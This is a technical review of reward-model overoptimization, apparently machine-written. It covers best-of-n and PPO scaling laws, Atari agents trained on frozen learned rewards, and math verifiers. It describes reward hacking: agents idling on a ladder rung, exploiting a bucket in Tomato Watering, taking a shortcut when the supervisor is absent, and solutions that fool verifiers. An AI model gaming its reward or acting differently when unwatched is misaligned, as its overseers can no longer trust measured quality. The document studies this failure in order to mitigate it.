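# Testing reward-model overoptimization findings against unit tests, exact answers and rule-based checkers

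## The experiment with a learned gold model and what it left untested

Reward-model overoptimization is a failure that can occur when developers tune an AI system against an estimate of quality. For many tasks nobody can compute how good a response is, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to estimate it and push the system toward responses that get high estimates. At first the responses improve. Past some point the estimated score keeps rising while actual quality levels off and then drops, because the reward model has misjudged a growing share of the top-scoring responses. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure loses its worth once people start aiming at it.

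*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported measurements that much later work builds on, but it used the output of another learned model as a stand-in for true quality. A smaller set of experiments measures quality with a program instead. The program may compute a game's score, compare a response with the known answer to a math problem, run hidden unit tests (short scripts that run a piece of code and check its output), or check compliance with formal rules. Whether the 2022 findings hold when a program measures quality depends on exactly what they were and how strong the evidence for them was.

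### Policies, reward models and KL distance

The policy is the model that produces the responses. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit the reward model so that the preferred response gets the higher number. The proxy reward is the score that selection or training pushes up. The gold reward is the score that researchers treat as the truth when they evaluate the outcome. In the strict sense, overoptimization begins when the gold reward stops rising and starts to fall while optimization of the proxy continues.

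Developers commonly optimize against a proxy with best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, without changing the policy's weights. Reinforcement learning changes the weights in many small updates so that high-scoring responses become more frequent. The standard reinforcement learning algorithm in this literature is proximal policy optimization (PPO).

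To compare both methods on one axis, researchers measure how far the optimized policy has moved from the initial one using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL distance. This is the average, over responses from the optimized policy, of the logarithm of (probability under the optimized policy ÷ probability under the initial policy). With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. At 5 nats, a typical response from the optimized policy is about 150 times as likely as it was under the initial policy.

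For best-of-n the distance follows from n alone. Rank every response the policy could give by its proxy score and describe each by its percentile u, between 0 and 1. One random draw has a uniformly distributed percentile. The best of n draws has the density n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density under the density itself gives

KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

That comes to about 5.0 nats for n = 400, 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000. Sampling sixty times as much, from 1,000 to 60,000, adds only about four nats. The calculation doesn't depend on the proxy, so an excellent reward model gives the same KL as a useless one at the same n.

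The derivation assumes that the n draws practically never repeat. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound. The bound is close when n is not too large and each response is very improbable, as with long free text. For a policy with two equally likely outputs, the true distance never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. This discrepancy matters more when an analyst counts only short final answers as outputs.

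### A model in the place of the human judge

Measuring how gold reward changes with KL takes an enormous number of human judgments, so no one had measured the effect carefully. Gao and colleagues instead took a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which OpenAI had built for its instruction-following system InstructGPT, and treated its score as the ground truth. A model used this way is called a learned gold model.

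The rest of the experiment copies the RLHF pipeline, with the gold model as the judge. The researchers started with GPT-3 policies, mostly of 1.2 billion parameters and in some runs of 6 billion, fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations. A policy produced pairs of responses to the same prompt. The gold model scored both, and the higher-scoring response always won the comparison, so the labels had no noise. The researchers generated 100,000 synthetic comparisons this way and held back 10,000 for validation. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest, and dropped two even smaller proxies that barely beat chance. Then they optimized a policy against each remaining proxy, with best-of-n or PPO, and used the gold model to score the results along the way.

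They set the average reward of the initial policy to zero and scaled the gold scores to unit variance. A gold reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the initial policy's average.

### Two formulas and their peaks

Because KL behaves like a squared distance, the formulas use its square root, d = √KL. For best-of-n the gold reward follows

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning

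R(d) = d(α − β log d).

In both formulas, α sets how fast the gold reward rises and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Each method has its own coefficients, which change with the proxy's size and the amount of training data it was given.

Differentiating each formula gives its peak. For best-of-n, the derivative of αd − βd² is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper labels α/2β the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the peak distance and therefore four times the KL. For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α − β log d − β, which is zero at log d = α/β − 1. The peak is therefore at d = exp(α/β − 1), with height β·exp(α/β − 1), and the gain falls back to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak.

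The number of samples needed to reach the peak depends heavily on β, as hypothetical values show. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. With β = 0.1, the peak moves to d = 5, or 25 nats, which takes about 200 billion. A best-of-n experiment that stops at a few hundred samples and finds no decline may therefore be consistent with the formula, because it covers only the rising part of the curve.

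Why should the curve turn down at all? Gao and colleagues borrow two terms from a taxonomy of Goodhart effects by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. Suppose first that the proxy equals the gold reward X plus independent noise Z. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for lucky noise. If both are normally distributed, a response with proxy score p has the expected gold reward

E[X] + (p − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

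When the noise varies as much as the gold reward does, each additional point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward. This is the regressional Goodhart effect. Under these assumptions, it makes gold reward rise more slowly than proxy reward but cannot make it fall.

The extremal Goodhart effect can make the gold reward decline. It occurs when optimization pushes responses outside the range of the proxy's training data, where relationships that held within that range no longer hold. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn that longer is always better, and a policy optimized against it will ramble. The paper attributes the decline, and with it most of the β term, to this effect. It attributes the shortfall of α relative to the slope of the proxy reward to the regressional effect. These attributions are interpretations of a fitted curve, and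 the two effects separate less cleanly than the algebra suggests. A reader of the accompanying forum post objected that the effects need not separate so neatly. The first author, who posts as leogao, replied that a subset of regressional cases separates cleanly but conceded that the rest is blurry.

### The regularities

Seven findings from the 2022 experiments can go to the test against a programmatic ground truth, meaning a gold reward that a program computes.

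1. The gold reward rises and then falls as optimization of the proxy continues. The proxy reward meanwhile keeps going up.

2. The curve has a predictable form. The researchers settled on the best-of-n formula when they had data up to n = 1,000, and only afterwards ran n = 60,000, so the fit at 10 nats was a real advance prediction. They picked the reinforcement-learning formula by trying several. It has an infinite slope at d = 0 and so cannot be right near the origin. For the proxy reward itself they found no satisfactory formula.

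3. Larger and better-trained proxies help. As the proxy grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of its size; for reinforcement learning α barely moved and β did the work. More comparisons also raised the gold reward, but below about 2,000 comparisons proxies of every size stayed close to chance. Repeating the same data four times brought nothing, whereas four times as much fresh data brought a clear gain.

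4. The size of the policy barely matters. The 6-billion-parameter policy started higher than the 1.2-billion one and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between proxy and gold was almost the same.

5. A KL penalty acts like early stopping. Such a penalty subtracts from the reward in proportion to the policy's drift. Runs with different penalties traced the same curve of gold reward against KL and merely came to rest at different points on it. At a given KL the penalized runs did reach a higher proxy reward, which bought no measurable gold.

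6. Reinforcement learning spends more KL than best-of-n, both on the way up and on the way down. The distance grows with log n under best-of-n and roughly with the square of the number of steps under PPO. The paper therefore warns against using KL to compare amounts of optimization across methods. With proxy reward on the horizontal axis the two methods look much more alike, though reinforcement learning peaks at a higher gold reward.

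7. Refreshing the proxy helps. If developers collect new labels and retrain the proxy k times along the way, each round covers a distance of d/k. Adding up k rounds of (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) gives d(α − β log d + β log k), a gain of βd log k over a single round.

These findings are not equally well supported. The paper derives the gain from refreshing but does not test it experimentally. The derivation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances d/k add. The equivalence of the KL penalty with early stopping was observed, but the result is fragile; leogao wrote that other hyperparameters had not always led to it and that he trusted it less than the paper's other results. The advance prediction for best-of-n is the most impressive of the findings.

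### How the findings have fared with other learned judges

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the main curves with open models, using a policy of 1.4 billion parameters, proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion, and a gold model of 7 billion trained on human preferences. They ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500, a KL of about 8.4 nats, which took about 700 GPU-hours for 1,000 prompts. Even at that scale, the decline in gold reward was hard to see until they deliberately mislabeled a quarter of the training comparisons. The decline was clear with PPO, which moves the policy much further in KL. A KL penalty large enough to eliminate it (a weight of 0.2) also noticeably lowered the final gold reward, much as stopping well before the peak would.

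The 2022 paper had no clean law for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one in September 2026 in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-n with n up to 8,192. The highest achievable gold reward grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2 percent of the variation, but the plain logarithm explained 99.0 percent, so the steeply diminishing return is much better established than its exact shape. The learned gold model judged all the answers, although about a third of the training prompts concerned coding and another 8 percent mathematics, where a program could have judged at least some of them.

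The evidence on policy size is now mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the 2022 finding of weak dependence on policy size rests on two sizes, and lists it alongside results that point other ways. In earlier reinforcement-learning work, more capable agents often exploited faulty rewards more, while in a study of methods that train directly on preferences, a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimized less than one with 1 billion. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing policies of four sizes against learned judges. When the judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached its peak gold score around training step 130 and the 4-billion one around step 320, while the two smaller ones were still near their best when training ended after about 460 steps. When the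 judge gave its verdict immediately, larger policies scored higher. These results do not overturn the 2022 finding, because the peaks are given in training steps rather than KL and the policies were not trained with PPO. They do make the weak effect of policy size the regularity to trust least outside its original setting.

### The caveats in the original paper

Gao and colleagues cautioned that their synthetic setting might not transfer to real ones, because reward models may correlate substantially with one another. In their experiment, the gold model and the proxies shared the GPT-3 architecture and the same kind of pretraining, and they differed mainly in size. If both overrate confident, well-formatted nonsense, optimizing against the proxy will produce it and the gold model will give it high scores. The correlation would then hide overoptimization, because the measured curve would keep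 rising where a human reader's scores would have fallen.

A learned gold model can also err in the other direction. It too was trained on a limited range of responses, and a heavily optimized policy may produce responses outside that range. Part of a measured decline could then come from the gold model's errors on unfamiliar text. Researchers cannot determine from the gold curve alone which of the two distortions is present, or how large either is.

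The problem persists with newer models. In the story-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues, the gold judge, the proxies and the policies all come from the Qwen3 family, and the proxies learned from the gold judge's labels. Under this judge, policies trained with quick-verdict proxies beat those trained with reasoning proxies in seven of eight matched settings. The researchers then had a different learned judge, also a Qwen3 model, compare outputs from two of those settings. The quick-verdict side won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to even to show whether its advantage holds under the second judge.

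The other large caveat is that all the reported experiments used a single environment, InstructGPT's mixture of natural-language instructions. The researchers mention visually similar results on WebGPT, a question-answering system with a browser, but they say their results are valuable mainly to the extent that they reflect a general phenomenon, and they call for tests in other environments. Experiments with games, mathematics and code can provide such tests.

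The researchers mostly kept PPO's default settings, and other settings might show other trends. They thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the laws might break down for systems that can. In the forum discussion, leogao distinguished three gaps in RLHF: between the training data and the responses that optimization later produces, between the data and what the reward model learned from it, and between the data labels and what people actually want. The experiment captures the first two but leaves out the third, and he thought it plausible that the third contains most of the difficulty of getting a system's objective right.

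### What changes when a program supplies the truth

A program that compares an answer with the number in the answer key shares no pretraining or neural architecture with the proxy, so it cannot share the proxy's bias toward long or confident answers. It is also consistent, as a unit test applies the same check to the ten-thousandth bizarre program as to the first. A fall in the gold reward is therefore hard to blame on the checker, and a continued rise is hard to attribute to a bias it shares with the proxy. This holds as long as the program's verdicts are correct, which is not always the case.

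The reward scale also changes, because a learned gold model returns a real number that can be arbitrarily low, while a program usually returns pass or fail. The average gold reward over many prompts is then an accuracy between 0 and 1. The best-of-n formula goes to minus infinity as d grows, so it cannot describe an accuracy over the whole range. The formula for the regressional effect assumes a normally distributed gold reward, but a pass-or-fail reward has only two values. The proxy's labels change too. Two correct solutions tie, so researchers often train the proxy to predict whether a single solution is correct instead of which of two is preferred. This kind of learned model is called a verifier. Game scores are the main exception to these changes, since they can take many values.

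These differences affect what counts as a replication. With a binary gold reward, the gold score can still rise and then fall, and a larger proxy can still help. The two-coefficient formula may not fit, but that would be little evidence against the other findings.

Programs can judge correctness only in some domains, such as games, many math problems, code with tests and rules with a formal definition. RLHF was developed around tasks like summarizing, advising and answering open questions, where no such program exists. Models may learn to exploit different weaknesses in the two domains. A rambling essay may please a hurried human labeler, but a rambling derivation with the wrong final number fails the check however well it reads. An experiment on math problems can show that overoptimization does not depend on having a learned judge, but it cannot measure how much overoptimization occurs in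 essays.

### Two kinds of test

Experiments that use a programmatic ground truth fall into two easily confused groups, which differ in where the proxy's training labels come from.

In some experiments, the proxy learns from the same ground truth later used to score the outcome. For example, a verifier may be trained on solutions marked right or wrong by an answer key, then used to select among new solutions that are also scored by answer keys. This is the 2022 design with a program in place of the gold model. Because the proxy had the correct target, any failure comes from limited data, limited capacity or the shift in responses that optimization causes. Such experiments are directly relevant to the regularities about proxy size and training data, since with enough of both the proxy should approach the ground truth.

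In other experiments, the proxy has learned from something other than the gold signal, most often human preferences between responses, and researchers apply it to tasks that a program can check. For example, a reward model for chat assistants might pick among ten solutions to an algebra problem. This is closer to how developers use general-purpose reward models in practice, but the proxy is trained toward a different target from the one the checker measures, a mismatch that the 2022 design deliberately avoided. More preference data may not help, because people may prefer a friendlier explanation, or one with tidier steps, over the correct one. If such a proxy fails to raise accuracy, it may predict human preferences poorly, or it may predict them well when they have little to do with correctness, and the gold curve looks the same in both cases.

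## Atari agents judged by the game score

Four years before the experiment with a learned gold model, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI trained agents to play nine Atari games without giving them the score (*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, 2018). A learned reward model was the proxy and supplied the reward during training, while the game score, computed by a program, was the gold reward. In most runs the score also determined the reward model's training labels, so the proxy's target was very close to the gold reward.

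### From clips of play to a reward model

An expert game tester first played three to nine episodes of each game. The agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. It began by imitating the tester's demonstrations and then played on its own. After every 100,000 steps, the researchers drew random pairs of 25-step clips (about 1.7 seconds each) from its play. An annotator marked the better clip in each pair or called a tie.

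The reward model takes four consecutive observations of the screen and returns a number r. For clips A and B, it predicts

P(A preferred) = exp(Σ r over A) / (exp(Σ r over A) + exp(Σ r over B)),

and training adjusts the network until these probabilities match the labels. Only the sum over a clip enters the formula, so a label carries little information about which moment in the clip earned the points.

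In most runs the annotator was a short program that picked whichever clip had earned more points. The researchers had hidden the end of each episode from the agent, so in every game but Pong the program also applied a penalty when a game ended. The labels therefore followed the score closely but not perfectly. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent never learned to surface for air because the penalty was too small to outweigh the points it gained by staying down to shoot.

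The full schedule had 6,800 labels, 500 given at the start and the rest at a falling rate over 50 million steps. Reduced schedules had 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels. Even the full schedule covered less than 1 percent of the agent's play. In some runs the researchers added up to 1,000 automatic labels, which ranked clips from the demonstrations above clips from the agent's early play.

More labels helped in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert, provided the agent also had demonstrations. Breakout and Seaquest showed no clear trend. In Beamrider without demonstrations, the score peaked with few labels and fell as more were added.

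In a smaller set of runs, human contractors labeled the clips, and their labels trained the proxy toward goals that differed from the game score. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes earn more proxy reward by losing the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down deaths, which the score ignores, and the agent became passive. The runs with synthetic labels largely avoid this mismatch.

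### Freezing the reward model

For each of the nine games, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the best-scoring seed under the full schedule and trained a new agent from scratch against it for 50 million steps. The new agent did not score significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a reward model that was still being updated, even though it had a fully trained reward model from its first step. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

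The paper plots the training curves for these three games, with one seed per game. In each, the return predicted by the reward model rose while the game score fell sharply. By comparison, with automatic labels that continued during training, the agents had averaged about 35,000 points in Hero, 3,000 in Montezuma's Revenge and 52,000 in Private Eye.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes what two of the agents did. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to get a key, but the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, the agent paced left and right below the window where a suspect was hiding and usually didn't jump up to catch him.

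Such loopholes are likely because of how the reward model learned. In successful play, the agent reaches the top rung shortly before the key. A model fitted to short clips can assign part of the key's reward to the rung and still predict the labels well. An agent that waits on the rung then collects that reward at every step. Ibarz and colleagues found that the learned reward tracked the score well in most games over 1,000 steps of ordinary play, but less closely over 25 steps. They attribute the exploits to imprecisely timed rewards. This fits the extremal Goodhart effect, since endless waiting is outside the range of behavior where the model was accurate, and checking the model on ordinary play would have given little warning.

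The gold reward clearly fell, but the rise before the fall is harder to attribute to the proxy. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on preference labels without demonstrations made no progress. So at least some of the points that the frozen-model agents lost had probably come from imitating the tester. In the 2022 experiment, by contrast, optimizing the proxy produced both the initial gain and the later loss.

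### Training with a steady supply of labels

In the ordinary runs, Ibarz and colleagues updated the reward model after every 100,000 steps, using clips of the agent's recent behavior. Once an exploit became common, it appeared in the clips and was labeled as earning nothing, so the model's reward estimate for it fell. The researchers still saw temporary drops in score while the predicted reward rose, especially when they added errors to the labels. They found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models.

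The number of labels can't explain the difference, because each frozen model had already learned from a full schedule of labels. The frozen runs lacked labels on the new agent's own behavior.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) had earlier reported a similar failure when all the labels were collected at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't score any, and the same volley repeated endlessly. Those labels covered only early play. The 2018 test is more demanding because the frozen models had learned from an entire successful training run. Three of them still failed with a second agent.

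The Atari results agree in direction with the 2022 prediction that refreshing the proxy raises the gold reward, but they don't measure the predicted gain. The runs compare about 500 updates with none, with no intermediate number tested. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimization in language models, with diminishing returns.

A refreshed proxy may also stay reliable only for about as much optimization as was used during the refresh. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports training new policies on reward functions that had been repaired and then frozen. The new policies were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But performance in the glucose task deteriorated when training ran for substantially more steps than the repair had used.

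### The score on the screen

Atari games show the score on the screen, which is the reward model's input, so there is a risk that the model will rely on the score display. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) trained reward models for Seaquest and Breakout on the true rewards, with the score visible, then blurred one region of the image at a time to see how the output changed. The output depended most on the ball's position in Breakout and on the score display in Seaquest.

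Seaquest updates the on-screen score at the same step as the reward, so a model can predict the reward by detecting that the digits have changed, without representing submarines or fish. Breakout updates the score one step later, too late to help with the prediction. Removing the score made the Seaquest model's output much noisier but did not change the Breakout model's output.

The noise damaged training less than one might expect. Agents trained on the Seaquest model's reward earned 712 points with the display and 540 without it. Scores for agents trained on the true reward fell further, from 1,746 to 934, so the missing display seems to have hurt the agents' play as well as the reward model.

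This confound does not affect the 2018 result. Ibarz and colleagues had replaced the score with a black background, as Christiano and colleagues had done before them, and Michaud and colleagues examined their own models. But the finding does mean that a game score is independent of the proxy only if it is hidden from the reward model. Otherwise, the proxy can copy the gold reward instead of learning the task. An experiment with that leak would tend to understate overoptimization, since a copied score is much harder to exploit than a guess about ladders and keys. Most tasks that need a reward model don't display a score.

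### How often a frozen model fails

One seed in each of three games shows that the failure can happen, but is little evidence of how often it does. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) ran a larger version of the frozen-model test in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, noting that the original took up half a page of the 2018 paper. Their main task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated robot runs and a program computes the true reward. For each setting they trained ten reward models from synthetic comparisons, froze them, and trained five new agents on each.

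McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original agent trained while the reward model was learning, and kept the number of comparisons fixed. With longer training, the original agent improved but the new agents did worse. The researchers suspect that a skilled agent fills the comparisons with good behavior, so the reward model learns little about the poor and middling behavior that a beginner goes through. If so, Ibarz and colleagues may have made failure more likely by picking the best seed, though McKinney and colleagues varied only training time, not seeds. McKinney and colleagues did not see the effect in their small tabular environments, where the reward model scores each of a limited set of states.

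With a single reward model, some new agents in one of those environments did much better than the original and almost as many did much worse, scoring near zero. Averaging five reward models removed these failures. The original agents did about equally well with one reward model or five, so a researcher who looked only at them would have missed the difference.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) provide a more recent count in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, where they used a frozen reward model as a baseline for their own method. They tested it on seven tasks, each with a loophole in its reward: three small grid worlds from earlier work, a fourth they built, and three standard simulated-robot tasks to which they added loopholes. A program separately computed true performance, without the loophole. They trained the reward model on early data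 that mostly or entirely lacked the exploit, then froze it and let the agent go on learning, with ten seeds per task.

In five of the seven tasks, training on the frozen model did as well on average as training on the true reward. One of the five was Ant, a four-legged robot. In one of its ten seeds, the predicted return rose far above anything the robot could have achieved, while true performance collapsed. The average over the ten seeds hardly moved, so reporting only the mean would have hidden the failure. One failure in ten seeds is also too little data to estimate the failure rate precisely, since the exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 45 percent.

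Results on the other two tasks look much worse. In Absent Supervisor, an agent can take a shortcut through a cell that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, but true performance always includes the penalty. The supervisor was always present in the early data and absent half the time later. Nine of ten seeds ended below the worst seed trained on the true reward. The return under the task's flawed reward also stayed low, so the failure looks more like a model that had learned the wrong reward than an agent that had exploited the loophole. In Tomato Watering, a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato. The observed return rose above what an agent could earn by actually watering the tomatoes, and true performance dropped.

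Freezing a learned reward is therefore often harmless, even under long training. Failure seems to depend mainly on whether the new agent reaches situations that the reward model's data covered poorly. This varies widely between tasks, and sometimes between seeds of the same task.

### Comparing games with the 2022 curves

The two-coefficient formulas can't be checked on these runs, because the 2018 paper plots reward against training steps, not KL distance. Converting training steps to KL distance wouldn't help much. Late in training, the Atari agent picks one of 18 actions at random 1 percent of the time and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. If the initial and optimized agents both act this way, each step of play on which their highest-valued actions differ adds about 7.4 nats, as much as best-of-n with n around 4,500. Over thousands of steps, the total would be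 far larger than the 10 nats at which the 2022 best-of-n measurements ended.

The experiments also didn't test the effect of proxy size, since every reward model had the same small architecture, and they didn't use a KL penalty. The training objective did include a term that kept the agent close to the demonstrations, and phasing that term out lowered scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. But the reward models in those runs kept receiving new labels, so the results don't show whether such a term delays the collapse under a frozen proxy.

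The label schedules come closest to testing the effect of training data. But all four kept adding labels as the agent changed, so a longer schedule provided both more data and more data about current behavior. Training new agents on two frozen reward models, one fitted to 1,133 labels and the other to 6,800, would have separated these effects.

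## Math verifiers trained on answer correctness

Best-of-n experiments on math problems are more directly comparable to the 2022 curves than the Atari runs are, because n determines the KL distance. An answer key replaces the game score, and the proxy is a verifier trained on the same kind of exact-answer label that later grades the solutions it selects.

### A peak at 400 samples

The earliest such experiment came before the 2022 paper. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic, with about 1,000 kept for testing. Two members of the team, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, later co-authored the 2022 paper.

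The researchers first fine-tuned a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters for two passes through the 7,500 training problems. They stopped there because longer training made the model's solutions too similar for sampling to help much. This generator then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program marked each one correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. The verifier started as a copy of the generator and trained for one pass on these roughly 750,000 labeled solutions. It learned to estimate, after every token, the probability that the whole solution would be correct. A version that gave only one estimate, at the end of the solution, overfitted quickly, perhaps because it memorized answers instead of judging the reasoning.

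At test time the generator wrote n solutions to each new problem, and a program checked the answer from the solution with the highest verifier score. Accuracy rose until n reached 400, a KL distance of about 5.0 nats, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that beyond this point the risk of finding solutions that fool the verifier outweighs the benefit of a wider search. The top verifier score among n samples can only go up as n grows, so the proxy reward rose while the gold reward, accuracy, fell. This is overoptimization in the strict sense.

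The verifier was trained on 100 solutions per problem, and the search sampled far more than that. A general type of mistake that occurs once in 1,000 samples would appear about 750 times in the training data, often enough to learn from, but a mistake specific to one problem might not appear at all. The solutions that fooled the verifier at high n may therefore have contained mostly problem-specific mistakes, though the paper does not analyze them.

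A single GSM8K curve could not confirm the 2022 formula for best-of-n, even if it peaked where the formula predicts. Under the formula, a curve that peaks at n = 400 loses only about 4 percent of its gain by n = 3,200, the largest number in the paper's voting experiment, and does not lose half until around n = 6 million. If verification had added 20 percentage points, the loss at 3,200 would be 0.7 points, which is hard to distinguish from noise on a test set of about 1,000 problems.

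Cobbe and colleagues also found that taking a vote on the final answer among the top-ranked solutions partly remedied the problem. With 100 samples, it worked best to include the top three to five solutions, and with 3,200 samples, about the top 30. A single wrong solution with a very high score wins under best-of-n but loses a vote among 30 unless other highly ranked solutions give the same wrong answer.

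With few training problems, Cobbe and colleagues' verifier brought no benefit over simple fine-tuning, much as the 2022 proxies stayed near chance below about 2,000 comparisons. When generator and verifier both had 175 billion parameters, verification began to help with fewer training problems than at 6 billion. But a large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse, and even a small verifier helped a good deal. Cobbe and colleagues took this as a hint that verifiers often rely on coarse heuristics. They normally used 100 samples per problem, fewer than at the peak, so these comparisons do not show whether a larger or better-trained verifier would have moved the peak to a higher n.

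The same rise and fall has also appeared with newer models. An informal experiment modeled on the 2022 paper used problems from MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than GSM8K. Some of the generators were weak, including a Zephyr model with 1.6 billion parameters. Classifiers trained on about 15,000 pairs of correct and incorrect answers chose among solutions to 1,000 other problems, and accuracy often rose and then fell. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) plots accuracy for n from 1 to 512 over five random seeds. Accuracy leveled off and in places declined with ordinary verifiers, but kept improving with the paper's proposed method. Because 512 samples amount to only 5.2 nats, these declines began no later than the one on GSM8K.

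### Three types of solution

A small example shows how a good verifier can produce a bad outcome. Suppose that for a certain problem the generator's samples are of three types:

- 49 percent are wrong and have a verifier score of 0,
- 50 percent are correct and have a score of 1,
- 1 percent are wrong and have a score of 2.

This verifier is excellent by the usual measures. It ranks a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen wrong one 98 percent of the time.

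Best-of-n returns a correct solution if no sample has a score of 2 and at least one has a score of 1. The chance that no sample scores 2 is 0.99^n. From this one subtracts the chance that every sample scores 0, which is 0.49^n. The accuracy is therefore

0.99^n − 0.49^n.

It starts at 0.50, peaks at about 0.93 for n = 6, and then falls to 0.53 at n = 64 and 0.08 at n = 256. The first term describes the damage and the second describes the benefit. The benefit stops growing after a handful of samples, because by then a correct solution is almost certainly among them, but the damage keeps growing slowly as n increases.

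Once n is large enough that a sample with a score of 2 is almost sure to appear, the verifier's near-perfect separation of the other 99 percent of samples makes no difference, because only the top scores matter. If such samples are rarer, accuracy still falls, but at a larger n. When they make up 1 percent of samples, the chance of drawing none, 0.99^n, drops below one half at n = 69. If they made up only 0.1 percent, this would happen at n = 693.

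In one variation, the developer keeps the same verifier and samples but picks at random from the solutions that score at least 1. In another, the developer again takes the highest-scoring solution, but the top 1 percent of samples are correct.

| Samples per problem | 1 | 3 | 6 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins, top 1% wrong | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| Random pick among scores of 1 or more, top 1% wrong | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
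| Highest score wins, top 1% correct | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The random pick levels off at 50/51, or 0.98, and never falls. In this example, the collapse comes from ranking solutions that score 2 above those that score 1, and using the same verifier only to accept or reject solutions avoids it. Voting among the top 30 of 3,200 samples on GSM8K probably helped for a similar reason. However, a developer has to know where to put the threshold, because one set just above 1 would accept only wrong solutions.

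### The ROC curve decides

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked out the general case in *ROC-n-reroll*. They consider one problem at a time, with a gold reward of 0 or 1, and describe the verifier by its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots T(F), the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts, against F, the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. Lowering the acceptance threshold from the highest score to the lowest traces the curve until the verifier accepts everything.

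Let π be the generator's accuracy on the problem with a single sample. The probability that a random sample falls below the threshold belonging to F is

ψ(F) = (1−π)(1−F) + π(1−T(F)),

where the first term counts wrong solutions and the second correct ones. The accuracy of best-of-n is then

1 − (1−π) · n · ∫₀¹ ψ(F)^(n−1) dF.

The quantity subtracted from 1 is the probability that a wrong solution scores highest. Any of the n samples could be that solution, and each is wrong with probability 1−π. A wrong sample scores highest if the other n−1 samples all score lower, which has probability ψ(F)^(n−1). The integral averages this probability over the scores that wrong solutions receive. For a perfect verifier, the expression reduces to 1 − (1−π)^n, the probability that at least one sample is correct. For the example with three types of solution, it again gives 0.99^n − 0.49^n.

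The formula also shows when more sampling can reduce accuracy. Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy never falls as n increases if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right. The slope at each point is the ratio of how often correct solutions receive a given score to how often wrong ones do. With a concave curve, a solution with a higher score is therefore always at least as likely to be correct. Overoptimization on a single problem is possible only if solutions with some higher score are less likely to be correct than those with a lower score, as with the scores of 2 and 1 in the example.

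This is close to the 2022 paper's distinction between regressional and extremal effects, applied to a pass-or-fail gold reward. A noisy verifier with a concave curve makes sampling less useful but not harmful. Sampling more solutions lowers accuracy on a problem only if, in some range of scores, higher-scoring solutions are less likely to be correct. If no problem in a test set had such a range, average accuracy could not fall. So unless the decline on GSM8K was noise, the top-scoring solutions to some problems were less likely to be correct than those scoring slightly lower.

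The limit for very large n depends only on the left end of the curve. If the curve starts at zero with slope T′(0), accuracy approaches

T′(0)·π / (T′(0)·π + 1 − π).

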